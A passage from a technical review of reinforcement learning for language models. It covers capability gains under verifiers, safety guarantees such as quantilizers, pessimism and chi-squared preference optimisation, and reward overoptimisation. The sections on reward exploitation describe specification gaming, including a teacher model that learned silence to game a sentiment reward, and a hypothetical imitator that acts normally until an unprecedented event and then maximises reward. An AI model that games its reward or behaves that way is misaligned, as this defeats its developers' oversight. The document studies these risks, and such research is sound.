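Wu and colleagues, who include four of ProRL's developers, found both gains and losses in the resulting models. The second ProRL model solved 39 questions outside mathematics and 9 in mathematics that its base model had not, but failed 175 questions across both categories that the base model had solved. The gains show that the model solves new questions within the budget, but they do not establish that the base model had no chance of solving them. ProRL's base model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so reinforcement learning had indirectly influenced it before ProRL's training began.

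Longer training can also erase gains. Wu and colleagues trained the same base model with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. After 30 steps, it had gained 13 OlympiadBench questions and lost 22. After 300 steps, it had gained 5 and lost 61, and pass@256 had fallen from 88.0% to 79.7%. Duration alone therefore doesn't explain ProRL's gains, which may depend on its mixture of tasks or its measures against narrowing.

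### Combining skills the model already has

A higher success rate at each step can make a long problem solvable, as in the earlier example of 30 decisions. With five steps, increasing the success rate per step from 30% to 70% raises the rate for the whole problem from 0.24% to 17%. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested whether training on single steps can have this effect.

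One study used four invented algebraic systems that were unlikely to appear in pretraining data. It trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with GRPO on single operations only, then tested them on problems combining two to five operations. Of the problems a base model failed in all 128 attempts, the trained model solved 22.6% at least one-eighth of the time, and its average success rate on those was about 60%.

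The improvement is much too large to be sampling noise, since a problem with no successes in 128 attempts probably has a success rate below about 2.3%. But the failures don't prove that the base model was unable to solve these problems. A model with a 0.24% success rate on a problem would fail all 128 attempts 73% of the time. The experiment does show that a model can improve on long problems without ever having sampled a correct solution to one in training. Wang and colleagues argue that this should be called a new capability even though it comes from stronger old ones. As they improved, some Llama and Gemma models became worse at single operations they had previously mastered.

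Other experiments disagree about when skills combine. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Training generalized to puzzles with more numbers and to solution forms absent from the training problems. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on separate mathematical skills after training, but these gains rarely helped on problems that required combining two skills.

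*Select and Improve* (2026) suggests that a model may need some examples of combining skills before reinforcement learning can improve that ability. Reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts worked well if supervised fine-tuning had included two-part problems. Without those two-part problems, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, although the model could solve the parts separately. This is in tension with *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), in which reinforcement learning taught a model to combine skills it already had.

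One possible explanation is that the tasks require different amounts of new knowledge. In the algebra experiment, the model only had to apply operations in sequence, whereas *OMEGA* tests the integration of different methods. Training on combined problems seems more dependable than training on separate ones. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on pairs of linked problems instead of single ones raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three from 40.3% to 69.4%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise found that training on combined tasks helped with the separate skills more than training on the separate skills helped with combined tasks.

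These composition studies show that training can make combinations much more likely, in some settings without any examples of the full combination. They do not rule out that a base model had some chance of solving the combined problems.

### Problems the base model failed 256 times

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a falling pass@k score can hide real gains. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model and tracked 265 problems, drawn from three other benchmarks, that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. After two passes over the training data, the trained model solved 70 of them at least once. After 20 passes, at the end of training, it solved 38 of them, but it could no longer solve 152 other problems that the base model could.

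A single success after 256 failures is weak evidence, because if two identical models had one success between them, it would fall in the later sample half the time. Chen and colleagues therefore counted repeated successes. If the success rate had not changed, five successes would all fall in the later sample about 3% of the time, and ten would do so less than 0.1% of the time. Of the 38 problems at the end, three had at least five successes, and one of these had at least ten. Because hundreds of problems were tested, chance could explain some of the weaker cases, but probably not the strongest.

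| Study | Failures before training | Highest likely success rate of the base model | Result after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 128 of 128 | 2.3% | 22.6% of problems solved at a rate of at least 12.5% |
| Chen and colleagues | 256 of 256 | 1.2% | 38 of 265 solved at least once, 3 at least five times |
| Wu and colleagues, ProRL v2 | 1,024 to 16,384, depending on the task | 0.29% to 0.02% | 48 questions solved at least once |

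In each row, "never" means that none of the base model's samples contained a solution. This kind of experiment cannot show that the chance of sampling one was exactly zero.

Chen and colleagues trace the losses to practice on problems the model can already solve. If one of eight answers is correct, the estimated success rate is 12.5%, which already puts pass@256 at nearly 100%. Further training on that problem can improve accuracy but not pass@256, and it concentrates probability on the solutions the model already favours. When they trained only on problems the model failed eight times out of eight, using the negative rewards described above, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. This set still includes problems the model can solve, since a model with a 99% chance of solving a problem in 256 attempts would fail its first eight about 87% of the time.

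Their method, which gives most weight to problems with few or no successes, raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, or from 16 problems to 19. On the other three benchmarks, it matched the base model or beat it by less than half a point. Ordinary GRPO scored 46.7% on AIME 2025, below the base model. Some of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed therefore results from how developers usually allocate practice across problems, and is not inherent in learning from a verifier.

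A rise in pass@k does not settle the argument either. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) found that training a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model raised pass@256 on GSM8K from 94.5% to 96.9%. They take this as proof that the model already had the knowledge before training, although the trained model solved more problems within 256 samples. Their better evidence is that simple classifiers could detect reasoning errors from the model's internal activity about equally well throughout training.

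Other studies of models' internals reach different conclusions about whether reinforcement learning with verifiers adds new behaviour. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* found 13 internal features whose association with reasoning was near zero early in training and clearly positive by the end, and interprets them as new reasoning behaviour. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) found that training follows an almost straight path, and concludes that it mainly amplifies patterns established very early. Neither finding shows how likely a base model was to solve a particular problem.

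### Supplying the missing coverage

Developers can also help a model reach its first successes by adding worked examples to its training prompts. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) put two worked examples in front of half the training prompts at first and gradually reduced that share to zero. They tested this on Q, a programming language that is rare in pretraining data. Before training, the model solved none of the test problems without examples in the prompt and 0.4% with them. Ordinary GRPO raised the success rate to 5.0%, and GRPO with temporary examples raised it to 26.3%, even though the test prompts contained no examples.

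The examples did little for the untrained model, but they helped it produce programs that training could reinforce. Both versions also gave partial credit for passing some tests, so even a group without a complete solution could provide a signal. But with a different training algorithm, the method lowered success on matrix puzzles from 8.7% to 1.7%.

Stored experience can serve a similar purpose. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains one model by reinforcement learning, then trains a second copy of the same base model with its help. The new model writes 15 of every 16 answers alone. In the last one, the earlier model replaces individual tokens where it strongly disagrees with the new model's choice. Training uses that answer only if it is correct, and the help stops after 60 steps. Because both models share a base and learn from the same problems, the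 help adds no outside solutions, but it saves the second model from rediscovering what the first run found.

Training on easier problems first gives the model intermediate stages on the way to harder ones. In the five-step example, when the model gets each step right 30% of the time, only 3.8% of groups of 16 attempts contain a success. Once practice on single steps has raised per-step accuracy to 70%, about 95% of groups contain a success, and training on the full problem can begin.

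Cai and colleagues ordered problems by difficulty and added solutions from a teacher model. In each of three rounds, they used 256 samples per problem to find the limit of the model's ability. The teacher then wrote solutions for 10 problems that the model could barely solve and 10 just beyond its ability. The model learned from these solutions and then trained with ordinary GRPO, with the range of difficulty adjusted to its results. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary GRPO alone lowered it by 0.5. The gain shows that a very small number of solutions to problems near the limit of a model's ability can extend what it can solve, but the teacher supplied solutions that the model's own sampling had missed.

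Full distillation takes this further by training the student on a large collection of a teacher's solutions. The student trains offline, without exploring or needing a verifier. Wu and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions with DAPO, using the same 7-billion-parameter base model and problem set. On Minerva, fine-tuning gained 28 problems and lost 18, while DAPO gained 12 and lost 34. DAPO still scored higher on a single attempt, with 40.8% against 36.0% for fine-tuning.

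Offline training can therefore expand the range of problems a model can solve more than online training does, if it uses solutions that another model or a person has already found. DeepSeek-R1 developed much of its reasoning through reinforcement learning before smaller models were distilled from it. Those models could learn from its outputs instead of exploring only because DeepSeek-R1 had already explored during its own training.

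### New mathematics and search at the time of use

AI systems solved major open problems in mathematics in 2026, so their outputs now go beyond recorded human solutions. In September, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. This dispute over credit does not affect the proof's correctness.

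About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, or roughly 100 years of work for a single agent. During this inference-time search, the agents could try many approaches, build on partial results and check their work, but the model's parameters did not change. The simplest form of such a search is repeated independent sampling, which pass@k measures. A coordinated search can reach solutions that independent attempts would almost never produce.

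The proof therefore doesn't show how much came from exploration during training. Reinforcement learning may have taught the model how to conduct a long search, or made each step reliable enough for the search to succeed. A model trained only on recorded reasoning might also have succeeded with enough agents and a good checker. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare versions of one model with and without reinforcement learning, using the same search budget and tools. The result does refute the broader claim that a model can produce only what its data already contain.

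Search has been less successful where checking an idea is slow and expensive. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that two models had failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models could test their ideas, so access to feedback was not enough. Part of the reason may be that training experiments are slow and noisy, whereas a proof checker can reject a wrong step at once. Two newer models that already knew of the human method did better but did not fully solve the task.

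## What staying close to the data can guarantee

Exploration can make rare responses common, and some rare responses are harmful. A developer may therefore prefer a model that gives only responses its data support. Theory can make that aim precise, but the strength of the guarantee depends on how training measures closeness to the data.

### A cap on probability ratios

The simplest guarantee comes from limiting how much more likely training can make any response. Suppose that for every prompt and response

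$$\pi(y \mid x) \le C\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Adding up this inequality over all harmful responses shows that the policy's rate of harm is at most $C$ times the reference model's. If the reference model causes a given type of harm one time in a million, the policy causes it at most $C$ times in a million. The argument doesn't require a reward model or knowledge of which responses are harmful.

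Best-of-N sampling satisfies the cap with $C = N$, because it can keep a response only if one of the $N$ draws produced it. For rewards between 0 and $R$, the exact optimum of the standard KL-penalised objective also satisfies the cap, but with the much looser $C = \exp(R/\beta)$ given earlier. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that would allow the probability of a one-in-a-million harm to rise to 2.2%.

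The cap limits rare good behaviour in the same way. If the reference model solves a problem one time in a million, a policy with $C = 100$ solves it at most one time in 10,000. Raising the success rate to 50% requires a $C$ of at least 500,000, and a cap that loose would also allow an equally rare harmful behaviour to reach 50%.

The guarantee is also only relative to the reference model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that on many prompts, a model's chance of producing a harmful response is low but not zero. If that chance is one in a million for the reference model, a billion responses would include about 1,000 harmful ones, and with $C = 100$ the new model could produce about 100,000. On a prompt where the reference model's rate is 1%, $C = 100$ allows any rate up to 100%.

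### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) designed a decision rule, the quantilizer, around this cap. It ranks the actions of a trusted base distribution by a proxy reward, then picks at random from the top fraction $q$, weighting actions by their probability under that distribution. With $q = 0.1$, it picks from the top 10%, so no action becomes more than 10 times as likely as it was under the base distribution. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, the expected cost of using this quantilizer is at most 10 times that of using the base distribution.

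Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's proof that no strategy has a better worst-case guarantee than quantilization when the proxy reward leaves out only costs. In the worst case, all the hidden cost falls on the action whose probability rose by the largest factor. Suppose one action has a base probability of 1% and a hidden cost of 100, and the others have no hidden cost. The average hidden cost is 1 under the base distribution and 10 under a policy that takes this action 10% of the time. Since only the largest increase matters, the best strategy raises the probabilities of the highest-scoring actions up to the cap and never takes the rest.

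The guarantee fails if the proxy can also omit unlimited benefits. Suppose half the base distribution's actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half have a hidden harm of 100. These average to zero, but a quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ might sample only from the harmful half. Carey shows that if hidden rewards are unbounded in both directions, only exact imitation of the base distribution preserves a guarantee.

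In Carey's experiments on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards, quantilizers did better than agents that fully optimised the reward. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ also clearly outperformed plain imitation at controlling a hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at driving a car uphill and at video pinball. The quantilizers were small networks trained on a few hundred to a few thousand demonstrations, so they only approximated the rule in the theorem.

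MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Caps on separate choices multiply, so if an agent picks from the top 10% at each of six steps, a particular sequence of six actions can become a million times as likely. For a language model that holds long conversations or carries out long tasks, a useful cap would have to cover the whole interaction.

### Pessimism

A ratio cap treats every response alike, however much the data say about it. Pessimism instead limits a policy where the data are thin. Suppose the learned reward $\hat r$ comes with an uncertainty $b(x,y)$, and the true reward $r^*$ always lies within $b$ of $\hat r$. A pessimistic method chooses the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest average of $\hat r - b$, the lowest reward that the data allow. If $V(\pi)$ is a policy's average true reward, then for any comparison policy $\pi^*$,

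$$V(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r - b] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\hat r - b] \;\ge\; V(\pi^*) - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[b]$$

The middle step holds because $\hat\pi$ has the highest pessimistic score. The final bound contains only the uncertainty about responses that $\pi^*$ gives. Poor coverage of other policies doesn't matter, because a response with an inflated estimate and little data has a large $b$, which lowers its pessimistic score.

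Suppose response A has an estimated reward of 0.5, accurate to within 0.05, and response B has an estimate of 0.9, accurate to within 0.8. Subtracting these margins gives pessimistic scores of 0.45 and 0.1, so the method chooses A. The method guarantees a result at most 0.1 worse than A, which is trivial here because it chose A, but B's true reward may be more than 1 higher. Pessimism protects against choosing a bad response because its estimate is too high, but it can also reject a good response that has too little data.

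For a language model, $b$ is hard to compute for every possible response, so common offline methods use the distance from the reference model as a rough substitute.

### Why KL divergence is a weak substitute

Suppose training moves probability onto a response that the reference model gives one time in a million. The table shows how much this adds to the KL divergence and to the sum of $\pi^2/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ used in the chi-squared penalty.

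| New probability | Added to KL divergence | Added to the sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0005 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 0.09 | 100 |
| 10% | 1.15 | 10,000 |

The sum of squares equals $C_{\text{avg}}$, the average coverage coefficient defined earlier, and it determines how much a reward model's errors can grow when the policy changes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big|\hat r - r^*\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{C_{\text{avg}}(\pi)}\;\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(\hat r - r^*)^2\big]}$$

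Suppose the reward model is wrong by 1 on the rare response and correct on all others. Its root-mean-square error on the reference model's samples is only 0.001. A policy that gives this response 10% of the time has an average error of 0.1, which is 100 times as large. This factor is the square root of the average ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probabilities, which is about 10,000 over the policy's samples. A KL divergence of about 1.15 doesn't distinguish this policy from a safe one, because harmless changes to common responses can produce the same value.

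Huang and colleagues therefore replace the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty, which in effect subtracts $\beta\, C_{\text{avg}}(\pi)$ from the average reward. Let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square error of the reward model on the reference model's responses. In a simplified version of their argument, the policy that maximises the penalised reward satisfies

$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \varepsilon\sqrt{C^*} + \beta C^* + \big(\varepsilon\sqrt{\hat C} - \beta \hat C\big) \;\le\; \varepsilon\sqrt{C^*} + \beta C^* + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta}$$

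where $C^*$ and $\hat C$ are the average coverage coefficients of $\pi^*$ and $\hat\pi$. The bracket holds the damage from the trained policy's own poor coverage, minus the penalty for it. The penalty grows faster than the damage, so the bracket never exceeds $\varepsilon^2/4\beta$, and $\hat C$ drops out. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $C^* = 4$ and $\beta = 0.0025$, the policy falls at most 0.04 short of $\pi^*$, however badly the data cover everything else.

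### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang and colleagues turn this penalty into an offline method, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), that needs no separate reward model. If $z$ is the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, DPO uses $\beta \log z$ as the response's implied reward. χPO uses

$$\beta\,(z + \log z)$$

and clips the difference between the two responses in a pair. The new term $z$ comes from the chi-squared penalty. The logarithm remains because a pure chi-squared penalty can push a response's probability to exactly zero, which breaks the step that expresses the reward in terms of the policy.

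With the added term, no ratio exceeds $1 + R/\beta$ at the exact optimum, which limits how far a reward can move the policy. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this bound is 11, compared with about 22,000 under the KL penalty. The probability of a one-in-a-million harm could then rise to at most 11 in a million, even if the learned reward for it were completely wrong, as long as that reward stayed within the range.

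With the best choice of $\beta$, χPO's shortfall against any comparison policy $\pi^*$ is on the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{avg}}(\pi^*)\,\log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

for $n$ comparisons and $|\Pi|$ available policies, times a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. This is a single-policy guarantee, whereas DPO's guarantee requires global coverage. The best $\beta$ depends on $C_{\text{avg}}(\pi^*)$, which a developer doesn't know. With a default value of $\beta$, the shortfall grows in proportion to $C_{\text{avg}}(\pi^*)$ instead of its square root.

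The theorem also assumes that the implied rewards of all available policies stay within a fixed range on every response. χPO's loss, like DPO's, contains only recorded responses, so it doesn't directly penalise probability that leaks to a response nobody compared. The range assumption excludes policies with large leaks, because a response whose probability rises from one in a million to 10% has an implied reward of about 10,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. Huang and colleagues note that a developer could in principle discard such policies in advance, but that this may be hard in practice, so they clip the loss instead.

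### An example where DPO trusts a guess

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses and $n$ comparisons. The reference model gives a safe response half the time, each of two rare responses with probability $1/(2n)$, and a worthless response the rest of the time. The safe response has reward 0.5. One rare response has reward 1 and the other 0, but the learner isn't told which.

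With 1,000 comparisons, there is about a 13.5% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. The data then fit both possibilities equally well, and training may settle on the wrong one. The table shows the resulting optimal policies at $\beta = 0.05$.

| Policy | Safe response | Rare response wrongly rated best | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 0.05% | 0.25 |
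| DPO | 4% | 96% | 0.02 |
| χPO | 99% | 0.5% | 0.50 |

DPO performs far worse than the reference model, and the recorded responses all become less likely, as in likelihood displacement. Both methods use the same wrong reward, but χPO moves little probability onto any response it overrates. A larger $\beta$ would fix DPO in this example, since at $\beta = 0.15$ it gives the safe response 94% of the time. Huang and colleagues extend the example so that every $\beta$ is either too small to prevent the error or too large to let the policy improve.

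Adding a supervised loss, which rewards the policy for keeping the reference model's responses likely, doesn't solve the problem. Earlier work proved a single-policy guarantee for this combination, but only if blending any two available policies gives another available policy. Networks with a fixed architecture don't have this property. In the example, the two candidate policies are mirror images and make the reference model's responses equally likely on average, so the supervised loss is the same for both. XPO uses the same term with the opposite sign as its exploration bonus, and its guarantee doesn't require the blending condition.

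Huang and colleagues tested χPO on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline.

| $\beta$ | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

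At the usual setting of $\beta = 0.05$ and one pass over the data, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the noise. χPO does better when training runs too long or the penalty is too weak. These results support the claim that χPO resists overoptimisation, but not that it reaches a higher peak than a well-tuned DPO run. They come from one small model on one task.

The theory also depends on the Bradley-Terry model. Huang and colleagues proved that if preferences can form cycles, no offline algorithm can offer a guarantee based only on coverage of the best policy, however many comparisons it has. With cycles, a response is best only if no other response is preferred to it, and checking this requires data about those other responses.

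### Close to an imitator is not close to the people it imitates

All these guarantees depend on distance from a reference model, which only approximates trusted behaviour. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that the difference between the model and the behaviour matters most for capable agents. Suppose trusted people never take some harmful action, but a model trained to imitate them gives it a probability of 0.5%. The imitator fits the people well, with KL(people ‖ imitator) of about 0.005. A policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it, but KL(policy ‖ people) is infinite because the policy gives some probability to an action the people never take.

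Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which assigns some probability to every computable pattern that fits the data. One such pattern is "act like the demonstrators until some unprecedented event, then maximise reward". If this pattern takes 20 more bits to describe than ordinary imitation, the imitator still gives it a probability of roughly one in a million. An agent that follows the pattern with certainty has a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 14 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), however long it acts.

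More demonstrations barely help, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions after enormous amounts of driving. Their result matters for safety when the reward is so flawed that policies that nearly maximize it are dangerous.

An experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text, tested part of the argument. A copy trained with PPO played a teacher, and the original model played a student. The reward was the positivity of the student's replies, as scored by a separate sentiment model. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens and was held to a total KL divergence of either 10 or 20 nats from the original model.

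The teacher learned to say nothing because an empty student reply earned a neutral score of 0.5, and short silent turns fitted many replies into a conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher used much of its budget early to establish the silence and then needed little more to continue it. With 10 nats, it established the silence only part of the time. GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's conversations to the 20-nat teacher's 88.7% of the time, and to the 10-nat teacher's 84.7%.

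A KL budget of 10 nats is enough to make a one-in-22,000 event certain. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence, so the policy was probably further from the human data than from the model trained to imitate it. The experiment shows that a policy can adopt a simple, unhuman pattern within a modest KL budget. It doesn't show catastrophic behaviour or test their claim that reward-maximising policies tend to be simple. A per-token penalty can also mislead, because longer conversations with the same total budget, and so less per token, contained silence at least as often.

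Limits on other distances can guarantee less than a limit on KL. A limit of 0.1 on total variation, the total probability moved, allows a policy to put 10% of its probability on a response that the reference model never gives, whereas any finite KL limit forbids it.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose making the imitator pessimistic. It considers every sufficiently plausible explanation of the demonstrations and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. An action therefore gets zero probability if even one of these explanations assigns it zero. The probabilities then add up to less than one, and the agent asks a person for help with a probability equal to the remainder. With high probability, any policy within a given KL distance of this imitator is also within that distance of the demonstrators. Nobody yet has a practical way to build such an imitator for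 a large language model, and Cohen and colleagues did not test the proposal.

### Safety constraints learned from fixed data

Another approach is to state safety as a constraint and learn it from comparisons. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, begin by requiring every response to have a cost of at most zero. They call this hard to solve with neural networks and, like earlier work, require only the average cost to meet this limit. The weaker condition permits rare severe violations. If 99% of responses have a cost of −0.1 and 1% have a cost of 9, the average is about −0.01, so the policy satisfies the constraint.

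Even the average constraint depends on coverage. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, study a policy that maximises one reward while keeping the average of another above a threshold. An offline algorithm learns both rewards from $N$ recorded comparisons. Leaving out constants, they bound the violation after $T$ optimisation steps by

$$\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{N s}} + \frac{1}{T}$$

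with probability at least $1 - \delta$. Here $d$ is the number of features, and $s$ measures how much the compared responses differ in the direction where they differ least. More computation shrinks only the second term. If $s$ is 100 times smaller, the algorithm needs 100 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. Latham and Moharrami point out that a reference model can give every response some probability and still have a very small $s$.

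They also apply pessimism to the constraint. A second algorithm raises the threshold by the possible error in the learned reward, so the policy it returns meets the original threshold with high probability. If it finds no policy that meets the stricter threshold, it reports the failure instead of returning a policy. These results assume that both rewards are weighted sums of known features and that the algorithm can compute exact averages.

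A developer cannot set an absolute safety threshold from comparisons alone, because comparisons show only differences in reward. One response can be safer than another even when both are unsafe. The developer therefore has to calibrate the threshold separately or require an improvement over the reference model, which is only a relative guarantee.

In a test on about 74,000 safety comparisons, Latham and Moharrami reduced the estimated violation from 0.24 to almost zero. The policy chose only between two recorded responses per prompt, and they measured the violation with the same learned reward they used in the optimisation. The test therefore shows that the optimisation works, but it doesn't show whether people would find the answers acceptable.

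Du and colleagues report that an online version of their method, which adds exploration bonuses, does not depend on the coverage of the original data. Trying uncertain responses and having people judge how harmful they are can therefore strengthen a safety guarantee, provided the trials do no harm.

Latham and Moharrami state that their guarantee holds on average over a fixed distribution of prompts and does not cover individual prompts or a different distribution. The same is true of the reward guarantee for χPO. If a policy does badly on only 1% of training prompts, its average performance barely drops, but users who mostly send such prompts would mostly get bad responses.

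Pessimism also addresses only the uncertainty that comes from having too little data. If annotators consistently prefer a confident false answer to an admission of doubt, more comparisons narrow the uncertainty around the wrong reward, so a pessimistic method restrains the policy less. A ratio cap still holds, because it doesn't use the annotators' judgments. But if the reference model gives the false answer 10% of the time, any cap of 10 or more allows the policy to give it every time.

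## How online and offline training exploit errors in the reward

A reward model can overrate a bad answer, and a test suite can pass a program that doesn't work. Only part of the harm from such errors comes from searching through new responses. Online training seems riskier because it does this search and reinforces whatever scores well, but offline methods also make models worse when training goes too far, and a model can learn to cheat from text alone.

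### Selecting responses by a flawed score

Suppose a reward model's score is a response's true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest-scoring of 100 responses has an average score of about 3.5 but an average quality of about 1.8. Half of the apparent gain is error, because choosing the highest score selects for large positive errors as much as for high quality. Quality still rises as the number of samples grows, but more slowly than the score.

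Quality can fall if a few errors are far larger than the rest. Suppose one response in 1,000 has a quality of −2 but a score of 10. The table shows what happens when a developer keeps the highest-scoring response.

| Responses sampled | Chance of keeping an overrated one | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 10% | 4.2 | 1.4 |
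| 1,000 | 63% | 8.0 | −0.4 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 10.0 | −2.0 |

Online training can reach the worst results in this table with fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt. Each update makes high-scoring responses more common in the next batch, so each round of selection builds on the last.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, credit Gao, Schulman and Hilton with the first extensive measurement of this effect, in 2023. Gao's group found that true quality follows a simple curve:

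$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data used to train it. Quality peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and returns to its starting level when $d$ is $e$ times that value, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times as large. If $a/b = 2$, quality peaks at a KL divergence of about 7.4 nats and is back at its starting level by about 55 nats.

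Rafailov and colleagues describe two common explanations for errors in the reward. The reward model may be wrong about responses unlike its training data, or it may have learned a misleading cue, such as length, that happened to go with good answers. Human labels on the policy's new responses can correct the first kind of error. They help less with a cue such as length if the annotators favour long answers.

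### The same decline without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit and samples nothing during training. Rafailov and colleagues tested whether it avoids overoptimisation. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC. SLiC is a related method whose loss is zero for a pair once the preferred response leads by a set margin. They tried seven values of $\beta$ for each method and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

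With all three methods, the policy's win rate rose and then fell as it moved further from the reference model. With a weak penalty, most runs peaked within the first quarter of a single pass over the data and then declined, so repeated use of the same examples cannot be the cause. Gao's curve fitted the offline win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. The smallest model's win rate began to fall almost at once, while the largest model's showed little or no decline under IPO.

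The usual training statistics did not indicate when response quality was declining. Under DPO and SLiC, a policy's accuracy at picking the preferred response had almost no relation to the quality of its own responses. Under IPO, the two were related, but the relation disappeared when Rafailov and colleagues compared only models of the same size. The loss was no better at predicting quality.

They attribute the decline to the gap in the DPO loss described earlier, which lets policies that favour uncompared responses fit the data as well as any other. To test whether training reaches such policies, they built a small artificial task in which each response is a path through a tree, and trained a network on one preference between two paths. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability onto some of the unseen paths while both compared paths became less likely, a simple case of the likelihood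 displacement described earlier.

Some of the offline decline seems to come from exploiting a misleading cue. In the summary experiments, response length predicted implied reward, most strongly for the 1-billion-parameter model and under tight KL limits. Penalising length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but did not remove the hump in win rate, and may have made it worse. Offline training can therefore extend a bias in the comparisons well beyond the range that annotators saw, even though it never scores the model's own responses.

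*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes humped curves as common among these methods. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) tested several proposed fixes on the same summarisation task, with two passes over the data. At $\beta = 0.01$, every earlier method except χPO still overoptimised. The paper's own method, IS-DPO, uses importance sampling, a standard correction for data drawn from a different distribution than the one of interest. With IS-DPO, quality held steady or kept improving later in training, at a much smaller KL divergence.

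### Verifiers that make mistakes

A verifier removes the guesswork of a learned reward, but it can still accept wrong answers and reject right ones. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed what random mistakes of this kind do to GRPO. Let TPR be the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and FPR the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The average advantage of correct answers then exceeds that of wrong ones by

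$$\frac{J}{\sigma}, \qquad J = \mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If half of a model's answers are correct, a perfect verifier produces a gap of 2. One that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones produces a gap of about 1.2. In Rad and colleagues' model, such noise slows learning but does not change where it ends, as long as $J$ is positive and the model sometimes answers correctly. If $J$ is negative, wrong answers take over.

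They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems with artificially corrupted rewards. As predicted, accuracy on held-out problems rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative, with the switch happening close to $J = 0$.

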